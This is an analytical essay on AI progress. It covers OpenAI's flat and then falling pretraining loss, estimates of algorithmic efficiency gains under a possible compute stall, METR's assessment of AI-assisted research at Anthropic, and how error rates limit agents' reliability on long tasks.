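Gains continued after o3. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) compares GPT-5.2, which came at the end of the flat period, with GPT-5.1. The score rose from 17.6% to 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of ARC Prize's puzzles, and from 29.6% to 77.0% on a test of finding one request in a very long document. Other gains were much smaller, such as 50.8% to 55.6% on a set of real programming tasks and 12.5% to 14.6% on the hardest mathematics problems. OpenAI also ran GPT-5.2 at a higher reasoning setting than GPT-5.1, so part of the improvement came from extra inference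 compute.

Inference compute cannot be the whole explanation, because some results also became much cheaper. On the original ARC puzzles, the most powerful version of GPT-5.2 scored just over 90% at about 1/390 of what o3's 87% had cost a year earlier. That factor overstates the usual saving, since the o3 result relied on 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. Still, if OpenAI had only been using more computation to get better scores, its costs would have risen.

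OpenAI may have improved pretraining without lowering the loss much. GPT-4o cost a quarter as much to use as GPT-4, with a similar loss. Prices do not track computation exactly, but the difference suggests that OpenAI had learned to reach the same loss with a model that took less computation to run. This also helps with RL, which needs the model to write a great many attempts.

GPT-4.5, a larger model released in February 2025, is an exception to the flat trend. Its loss was about the same as GPT-5.5's, which came out after loss had started to fall. So OpenAI could reach a lower loss in the middle of the flat period by building a bigger model. Its next releases returned to the old level, presumably because GPT-4.5 was expensive to run. The flat trend therefore reflects a business choice as well as technical difficulty, and it is poor evidence that pretraining had reached a limit.

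### Possible errors in the measurement

Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI switched to one with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one into 950 longer tokens. A model with a loss of 0.91 per old token has a total loss of 910 on the file, while a model with a loss of 0.91 per new token has a total of about 865. The chart would show no change, even though the second model's loss in this invented example is lower by about 0.045 per old token, or two years of progress at the earlier rate.

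Failing to correct for the change of tokenizer could therefore make GPT-4o look worse relative to GPT-4 than it was. That would not explain why loss stayed flat from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, or why it then fell, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph comes from the test data. Developers now train their models on more code, so a test made of code may exaggerate the models' general progress. Ivanov's measurements are evidence against this. He calculated the perplexity of 19 open-weight models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of results correlated strongly, and his conclusions hardly depended on which one he used. However, individual datasets did not always agree as closely, and OpenAI used a small amount of code from a single company. OpenAI's newer models may also have learned the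 habits of its own programmers.

The small sample makes each figure less precise, but it affects the comparison between models less. Every model was tested on the same code, so an unusually easy or difficult file would shift all the losses in the same direction. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that the pattern is an artefact, because the errors would have to reach about 0.1 to produce it, more than the whole gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

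### Why loss fell in 2026

More compute alone could have been enough. In the corrected Chinchilla fit, using ten times the compute optimally removes about a third of the loss above the floor, E. The floor for OpenAI's code is unknown. If it were 0.3, cutting the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about five times as much compute, and if it were 0.6, about 40 times. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, or 125-fold in three years, so a company that put a steady share of that growth into pretraining could have reached either figure. This is only a rough guide because the fit comes from small models and ordinary text.

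Better algorithms would produce the same chart as more compute. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of date, which would help separate the two explanations. If OpenAI had only used more compute, its models would lie along a single falling curve, whereas better methods would put the newer models below that curve, with a lower loss for the same compute.

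AI systems may also have sped up the research. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027 and, according to Lorica, expects AI to contribute to them. The break in February 2026 is harder to explain this way. The largest training runs usually take three or four months, so developers must have settled the methods for the first improved models by about the autumn of 2025. AI could more easily have helped with the models that followed.

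gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation: several delayed improvements arrived together. gw says OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI's supply of compute had kept growing in the meantime, which left it with a compute overhang, meaning more compute than its pretraining was using. Another five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, long enough for at least one larger run.

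gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis, the default that other explanations have to beat, and criticises METR's report for leaving it out. That seems right to me as a starting point for the size of the break, though Brockman had reasons to make a new model sound like a historic one.

If OpenAI spent 2026 catching up, the average over the whole period is a better guide for forecasts than the recent slope. From GPT-4 to the model with a loss of 0.76, about three and a half years later, loss fell by an average of 0.043 a year, less than a third of the rate since February 2026. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take OpenAI about 17 months at the average rate, compared with about five at the recent rate.

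Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December 2026, provides a partial check, because a backlog at OpenAI should not affect another company. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. METR warns against comparing the two curves directly because the companies used different datasets. With only two curves to go on, their shapes tentatively suggest that something common to both companies, such as more compute, better methods or help from AI, lowered loss faster in 2026, and that OpenAI was also catching up.

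### Why capability indices show no break

If base models suddenly improved faster, we might expect capability scores to do so too, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows a break in early 2026. Techkoll reports that the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a note of 5 December 2026. They think models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as those in long written reasoning. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while loss stays the same, and both indices let models use output tokens flexibly.

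Suppose an index rises by 15 points every year. In 2024 all 15 might come from better use of output tokens, while in 2026 eight might come from better base models and seven from better use of output tokens. The index would rise in a straight line even though the causes of progress had changed.

This requires the two sources of progress to offset each other fairly closely, which would be a coincidence unless something connected them. Competition for resources might connect them, since a company that returns to pretraining has less compute and fewer researchers left for RL. There may also be a break that a few months of noisy scores are not enough to reveal. METR describes such notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports.

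If the hypothesis is right, scores on tests that restrict output should follow pretraining loss more closely. The closest available example is WeirdML V2. As the hypothesis would predict, Epoch AI found that scores on it did not accelerate when reasoning models arrived. But they rose steadily through the years when OpenAI's loss was flat, so loss alone does not explain them.

A given drop in loss also doesn't always bring the same gain in ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A drop of 0.1 might greatly change what models can do at one level of loss and change it only slightly at another, so a break in one measure need not produce a visible break in the other.

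### Two companies that sped up at different times

Epoch AI found that progress accelerated in 2024. In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separated the results by company and found that the acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast, and it overtook its rivals, so its trend became the industry's. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate of increase also roughly doubled.

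The slope of OpenAI's capability trend doubled while its pretraining loss was flat. Anthropic's loss was falling over the same period, yet its capability trend did not accelerate until more than a year later. Falling loss was therefore neither necessary for faster progress at OpenAI nor sufficient for it at Anthropic. Two companies are a very small sample, but the comparison is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress depends on pretraining alone.

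The cause of Anthropic's later acceleration is disputed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes the acceleration and assesses how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to nostalgebraist, people usually credit coding agents, but the cause may instead be large-scale reasoning RL, which sped up Anthropic later than it did OpenAI. If each company sped up once, by a similar factor, one cause could explain both cases. Nobody credits AI assistance for OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, when coding agents were much weaker.

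The size of Anthropic's acceleration is uncertain too. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a sudden jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fit the data well. METR saw confidential evidence that neither writer had, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

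nostalgebraist wrote before either company had published its losses, and the new data complicate the argument. RL does not lower pretraining loss, so it can't explain why Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026. Even if RL caused the acceleration in late 2025, something else was improving pretraining soon afterwards.

### What kept growing

OpenAI's record is evidence against the claim that progress ends when pretraining stops improving. It is weaker evidence about how much progress slows, because reasoning models arrived while pretraining was flat, and the gains from first adopting a new method come only once.

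Ivanov's estimate is more useful here because all 19 models he studied were already reasoning models. They ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its release date and the perplexity of its base model. At a constant perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models. If the result carried over to the leading companies, a halt in pretraining progress would roughly halve their rate of improvement. It might not carry over if RL and inference compute became the only ways left to improve.

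Even that figure assumes that RL and inference compute can keep growing, as they did at OpenAI. A general stall in compute would prevent that. The flat years also do not establish that pretraining compute stalled, because loss measures the result of training, not the compute that went into it. OpenAI may have used the same compute on each model, or less, or wasted some of it on failed runs.

The recovery in 2026 may also have depended on growing compute. According to gw, researchers kept finding improvements during the flat years, and OpenAI could apply them all at once because it had accumulated spare computing power. If scaling stalled across the field, researchers could still accumulate ideas, but they would have no growing reserve of compute to test them or train larger models.

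## How far better algorithms could go without more compute

If training compute stopped growing, developers could still find ways to get more out of the compute they had. Estimates of their past efficiency gains range from less than twofold to 60-fold a year. But all these estimates come from years in which compute was growing quickly, and some researchers argue that this growth produced much of the measured progress. If they are right, a stall in compute would slow algorithmic progress too.

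### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure a better method by how much compute it saves. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that a better method shifts the curve of capability against training compute to the left. If the old method needs 6 × 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain score and the new one needs 10^25, the gain is sixfold. A developer that kept using 6 × 10^25 FLOP with the new method would get a model that the old method could match only with 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

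That last step assumes the saving is the same at every scale. If it is, two years of sixfold annual efficiency gains would let a developer with fixed compute match what the original method could do with 36 times as much compute.

One way to estimate the rate is to compare the compute and scores of past models. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), Ho and others did this in 2024 and concluded that pretraining had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain of nearly threefold a year. Comparisons over long periods are difficult because models soon reach the maximum score on most tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models and tests on a single scale of ability and difficulty, so that even models that never took the same test can be compared. It estimates the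 gain at about sixfold a year.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists two more estimates, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, which cover all of training and not just pretraining. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a far higher figure, 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. It looks at models that reached a given level of capability with less compute than any earlier model. A reader of the LessWrong version objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Measuring from inefficient models makes later savings look larger. The high figure may still describe how quickly the compute needed to match an existing result falls, but it is a poor guide to how fast the best models would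 improve on fixed compute.

A more basic problem with comparing past models is that the newest methods tend to appear in the largest ones, so it is hard to separate the effect of the method from that of scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this might cut the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of about ten, which would still leave a gain of roughly twofold a year.

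### Anthropic's training compute

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in models' capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. He said that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that some models used much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. The compute figures include RL, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*.

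For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A better model within about a year that needed less than a fifth of that compute would imply an efficiency gain of at least fivefold, close to the estimate from Ho and colleagues. But the two models come from different companies, and Grok 4 may have been inefficient to begin with.

Kaplan's statement also leaves out some of the compute behind these models. It covers "most" Claude models, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, probably used more. He also guesses that one of the smaller models may have learned partly from a larger one. If so, its own training compute would understate what Anthropic needed to produce it. The figures also don't cover the experiments that led to the better methods, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important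 resource" for AI research.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model under US export controls that limited its access to the best chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats this as a partial test of progress with fixed compute. The final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, equal to 2,000 chips running for about eight weeks. V3 needs only about an eleventh as much computation per token as Llama 3.1 405B. This large saving came from mixture of experts, a design whose benefit may also depend on scale.

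### Better data and better models

"Better algorithms" often includes better training data. Patel and Han tried to separate the two in an experiment published in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. The recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, differed in architecture, training algorithm and settings. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered with a classifier trained to pick out useful pages.

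Patel and Han then trained models on combinations of recipe and text, using between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. They could not use loss, because it depends on the text. For each recipe or collection, they worked out how much less compute it needed than the 2019 version to reach the same score.

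At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12.0-fold gain (1.51-fold a year), and six years of better models gave a 3.7-fold gain (1.24-fold a year). Changing both together gave about a 15-fold gain (1.57-fold a year). The two gains seem to overlap, since multiplying them would have given 44-fold. Patel and Han nevertheless found that the benefit of a new recipe depended little on which text they used. A sum of one effect for the recipe and one for the data explained 88% of the variation in scores.

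The measurements are noisy. The Pile, a collection designed for variety, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, perhaps because legal opinions and computer code help little with these tests. One newer recipe did worse than GPT-2 at the largest scale. Patel and Han also warn that they could do only limited tuning of each recipe, so the gains from models are less certain than their error bars suggest.

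The experiment's small scale matters more, since its budget of 10^19 FLOP is a ten-millionth of 10^26. According to Patel and Han, model research mainly helped by making larger training runs possible, for example by keeping training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. That benefit would not appear as a saving in a run too small to have those problems. Gains from better data, on the other hand, may shrink at larger scales, since Mohri and colleagues found that unfiltered text harms large models less. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in which most of the older web collections differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three.

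Better filtering doesn't need more compute, so it would remain a source of progress if compute stalled. But nearly all the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same web archive, and there is a limit to how much better a selection from a fixed archive can get. They did not test synthetic data or text written by experts, which might extend the gains. The experiment also leaves out RL.

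### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues make the most detailed case that algorithms depend on compute. They tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by testing the innovations behind it. In each test they changed one component of a small transformer, such as its training algorithm or the way it tracks word order, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. All of them together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate results.

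Published estimates for changes not covered by the experiments added further gains of about twofold from mixture of experts, threefold from data and 1.6-fold from better tokenizers. Multiplied together with the gains from the tested changes, these came to about 76-fold, which left a 290-fold gap.

They then looked for innovations whose benefit grows with compute. They trained three kinds of model at a range of sizes: LSTMs, modern transformers, and "retro" transformers without most of the improvements made since 2017. The modern and retro transformers improved with compute at almost the same rate, so those improvements cut the compute needed by about the same factor at every size. The LSTMs improved more slowly. They needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

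A second innovation of this type was the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data. Developers had previously relied on a 2020 scaling law by Kaplan and others, which recommended training larger models on less text. The two rules give similar results for small training runs but diverge for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues derived this difference mathematically by assuming that developers followed each rule in turn, though it is uncertain whether they did for many models.

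Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold gain from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, a 3.7-fold gain from the Chinchilla rule, and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, within a factor of 6.5 of the earlier estimate. Because gains multiply, the researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, where a 100-fold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one. On that scale, transformers and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the progress.

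The study extrapolates a very long way from its largest model, which had 29 million parameters. Small errors in the measured slopes would matter a great deal at 10^22 FLOP, although the two innovations kept a majority share when the researchers varied the difference in slopes by 25%. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Epoch AI puts the transformer's gain at large scale at 10-fold to 50-fold, well below 352-fold but still much larger than the gain from most other changes. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out RL, so it can't show whether the recent progress at Anthropic depends on scale in the same way.

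### Why the reference model matters

The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. Davidson's invented figures for mixture of experts illustrate this, with a gain of 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and 4-fold at 10^25. If the gain rises by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, that factor is (4/1.1)^(1/5), or about 1.29.

Suppose a company adopts mixture of experts, has no further ideas for five years, and increases its compute tenfold each year. The table shows its progress measured in two ways.

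| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over a conventional model | Gain over the previous year's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^20 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 10^21 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 10^22 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 10^23 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 10^24 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 10^25 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The company's algorithms seem to improve by 29% a year when compared with a conventional model, but they don't improve when compared with the company's own method from the year before. If its compute had stalled in year 2, the gain over a conventional model would have stayed at 1.8.

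Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example based on their own estimates. They imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture of experts and have a constant twofold efficiency advantage over conventional transformers. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but does not grow relative to a conventional transformer. Even certainty that progress relative to an LSTM will continue would therefore give no reason to expect any improvement on today's methods.

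Scale also affects which ideas researchers find. In the example, mixture of experts gives only a 10% gain at 10^20 FLOP, which a researcher could easily mistake for noise. If the same trend holds at smaller scales, it would look about 15% worse than a conventional model at 10^19 FLOP, Patel and Han's largest budget. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would make such methods harder to discover as well as less useful.

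### Would research adapt to a stall?

Davidson agrees that many innovations depend on scale, but he thinks this distorts current estimates only slightly. He is interested in whether AI could improve its own software faster and faster without more hardware, which is called a software intelligence explosion. Applying the historical rate of algorithmic progress to a world with fixed compute would overestimate progress, because part of that rate came from old ideas becoming more valuable as compute grew. The size of the error depends on how often people measure progress.

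Davidson guesses that AI companies compare their newest methods with those from a few months earlier. In the example above, compute grows about 1.8-fold in three months, which increases the gain from mixture of experts by only about 7%. A company that compares methods every few months is therefore mostly measuring how much new ideas help at its current scale, and they would help just as much if compute then stopped growing. Davidson doesn't know whether companies measure this way, and he asks them to publish the data.

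A stall would still mean a loss, however the gain is measured. In the example, moving from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would raise the gain from 4.0 to 5.2, and a company that couldn't get the extra compute would miss that increase, even though frequent measurement counts it as a return on compute and not as algorithmic progress.

Cunningham and colleagues accept Gundlach's evidence that past progress favoured large training runs. They illustrate the worst case with a simple formula: capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. With compute fixed at 100 units, raising algorithmic quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 leaves capability at 10,000 until compute grows.

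They also offer another explanation of the same evidence. Researchers may have found methods that work at large scale because compute was growing and they needed such methods. A company that expects ten times as much compute next year has little reason to look for a method that works best at this year's level. If compute stopped growing, that incentive would change, and researchers might find methods that make better and better use of training runs of a fixed size. Academic laboratories already do this to some extent because they can't afford large runs.

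This is plausible, but nobody has seen it happen at the frontier. The closest evidence is the rate of progress at small scale, where experiments need little compute and researchers have many chances to improve their methods. Cunningham and colleagues summarise Gundlach's results as 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, and Patel and Han's combined figure of 1.57-fold is close to the lower number. These figures suggest that progress on fixed compute would be slower but would not end. The small-scale rate may understate that progress, since leading developers would still have very large training runs after a stall, and a new method can help more in a large run than in a small one. They would also be trying much harder than anyone has so far to improve training at a fixed scale.

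### Compute for experiments

Better algorithms also depend on compute because researchers have to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training of released models, and the rest to experiments and other training. They report similar proportions for Chinese companies and for the open OLMo 3 models. A company can therefore keep its final training runs the same size, as Anthropic may largely have done, while using more compute for research.

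If scaling stalled, a company with these proportions could move half its experimental compute to the final run, making that run 5.5 times as large, or about a year's growth at the recent pace. But it could do this only once, and it would then have half as much compute for finding better methods.

Scale-dependent innovations make the compute shortage worse. With 10^26 FLOP, researchers can run 10,000 tests at 10^22 FLOP each but only 100 at 10^24. If the benefits of new ideas appear only in the larger tests, researchers can try far fewer ideas.

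More researchers, or AI systems doing research, could partly make up for running fewer experiments by choosing better ones. It is unclear how far this can go. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate from changes in relative prices how easily labour can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive. AI systems doing research also need compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In a stall, running those models would leave fewer chips for experiments.

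### A forecast for slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn the dependence on experiments into a forecast. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Y is the time horizon at 50% success, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so AC is the compute that the old methods would have needed. E is the compute used for experiments. The constant λ sets how much running more experiments helps, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Labour doesn't appear because the researchers assume that experimental compute is the bottleneck, an assumption that rules out a software intelligence explosion.

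When E grows at a steady rate, the model implies that A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Time horizons and compute both grew exponentially between 2019 and 2025. Whitfill and colleagues show that the growth rate of time horizons must then be proportional to that of compute, as long as training and experiments keep the same shares of total compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would lengthen the doubling time for time horizons from seven months to 14.

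In the model, algorithmic progress could continue for years after compute stopped growing, but it would fall far behind its old trend. As an illustration, suppose λ and β are both 1, and efficiency was tripling every year before the stall. Efficiency would then rise by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. After one year it would be 2.1 times its starting value, compared with three times without the stall. After five years it would be 6.5 times its starting value, compared with 243 times.

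The researchers checked the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use much the same methods but different amounts of compute, so if the theory is right, a tenfold increase in compute should always multiply the time horizon by about the same factor. A single slope fitted both families fairly well, with an R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after adjusting for how well each model balanced size and data. This is only modest support for the theory, because the time horizons levelled off slightly among the largest models and most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks.

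Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute, in which growth slows after about 2028. For tasks that take a person a month, the forecast date for a 50% success rate moves from 2029 to 2033, and an 80% success rate comes seven years later than the old trend implies. The delay is longer for the higher success rate because current models are further from it, so more of the remaining progress has to happen after the slowdown begins.

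The predicted dates now look doubtful because they rely on steady growth in time horizons. Epoch AI later found that this growth accelerated when reasoning models arrived, without a similar acceleration in training compute. Some other input must have changed, and a model that includes only compute can't show which one. The size of the delays is more useful than the dates, as a warning of how much a compute slowdown could delay progress if experiments really are the bottleneck.

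### Whether AI researchers could replace growing compute

A forecast that includes AI labour could be quite different. Cunningham and colleagues ask what it would take for AI progress to accelerate with no growth in human labour or compute. Better algorithms make AI more capable, which helps it find still better algorithms. The speed of this loop depends on the product of three quantities, and progress accelerates if that product is more than 1.

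The first quantity is the return to research. They set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. The second is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. They estimate this at 6.5 on a scale based on Epoch AI's capability index. The third is how much research effort increases with each extra point on that index. This increase would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

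The available evidence suggests a lower number. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff have reported that a recent model made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that is probably too high, but even if it is accurate, a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. In their model, a result below the threshold means that progress on fixed inputs continues but gradually slows. They add that the figure has been rising, so it could cross the threshold later. The calculation also assumes that algorithms help equally at every scale, which Gundlach's results call into question.

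### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how much AI already helps comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

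METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies largely on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, where scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than rivals' models.

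METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said it was very uncertain. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written article, METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and expected no serious shortage of compute for experiments over the next twelve months. If so, this fits Kaplan's account of progress through better methods and is hard to reconcile with any model in which training compute alone determines the rate of progress.

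Finding better algorithms also takes compute for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that METR gave AI too much credit for the acceleration. The post uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles what researchers can do, the company has good reason to double its experimental compute as well, and progress then doubles. Tadepalli therefore divides METR's 80% into 44% for AI and 36% for the additional compute.

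Barlark quotes an Anthropic researcher who told METR that staff were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", which supports the argument. The argument's main weakness is its assumption that the price of compute stays the same however much a company uses. If the price rises steeply with use, the company will buy less compute, and AI deserves more of the credit. nostalgebraist's explanation, that large-scale reasoning RL reached Anthropic later than OpenAI, would instead reduce the credit due to both AI and compute.

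If AI doubled researchers' output but the company couldn't add compute, as in a stall, Greenblatt's formula implies that progress would be about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.55), rather than twice as fast. The formula's exponents are an assumption, and the speed-up would be smaller if extra ideas are of little use without extra experiments to test them.

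## Whether more compute makes AI reliable

The argument from stubborn weaknesses is that some faults would remain however much data and compute developers had. Unreliability is the usual example. Better-trained models make fewer mistakes, so much of the dispute is about how much compute it would take to remove the last few errors, and whether another method would do it with less.

### Ability, accuracy and consistency

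A system can be unreliable in several ways. It may be unable to do a task, however many times it tries. It may be able to do the task but succeed in only a small share of attempts. It may be inconsistent, succeeding at a task one day and failing at the same task the next. Or it may give wrong answers as confidently as right ones.

Average accuracy can hide these differences. Suppose two models each succeed in half of their attempts at ten tasks. One always solves the same five tasks and never the rest, while the other has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt. If we pick a task at random and have each model try it four times, the first has a 50% chance of succeeding every time, and the second has a 6.25% chance if its attempts are independent. The first model is better for someone who knows which five tasks it can do, while the second is better for someone who can easily check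 the results and try again.

Real models fall between these extremes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 14 models on two sets of agent tasks, using 12 measures of how consistent the models were between runs, how robust they were to small changes in the task, how predictable their failures were, and how much harm those failures could do. Newer models were much more accurate than older ones, but only slightly more reliable.

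GPT-5's results suggest how a model can become more accurate without becoming more predictable. As a model improves, it begins to succeed occasionally at some tasks it used to always fail, and becomes consistent at others it used to complete only sometimes. The number of tasks with unpredictable results can therefore stay the same. The Princeton study dates from early 2026, so it doesn't show whether the current leading models still follow this pattern.

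### How small errors add up

Long tasks make small error rates matter. If each step succeeds with probability p and a single mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is p^n. The number of steps a model can complete half the time is therefore

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

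Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to defend further spending on scale. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of short questions, but it makes the achievable task ten times as long. The length of task a model can complete could therefore grow exponentially even while gains in accuracy per step shrink.

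The right-hand column of the table is less encouraging. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right can handle tasks of only ten steps if it must succeed 99% of the time. To complete 1,000-step tasks that reliably, it could make only about one mistake in every 100,000 steps.

The formula assumes that every step is equally risky and that the model never recovers from a mistake. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested how success falls as tasks get longer in 10,664 runs and found a roughly geometric decline, as the formula predicts. But the task's structure mattered almost as much as the model's ability. The steepest decline came in a task called Cipher, where one misapplied edit spoils every later step, even if the model reasons well afterwards. A model with the same error rate can complete many more steps when mistakes are easy to undo.

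### METR's time horizons

Most real tasks don't divide neatly into steps, so METR measures their length by how long they take a skilled person. It fits a curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

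GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, reached 4 hours 50 minutes, a figure METR's David Rein discusses in episode *47* of the podcast AXRP (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

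The trend is more certain than any single figure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The old task set had too few long tasks to distinguish between the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Estimates for less capable models have been steadier. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger task set, most new figures fell within the earlier confidence intervals.

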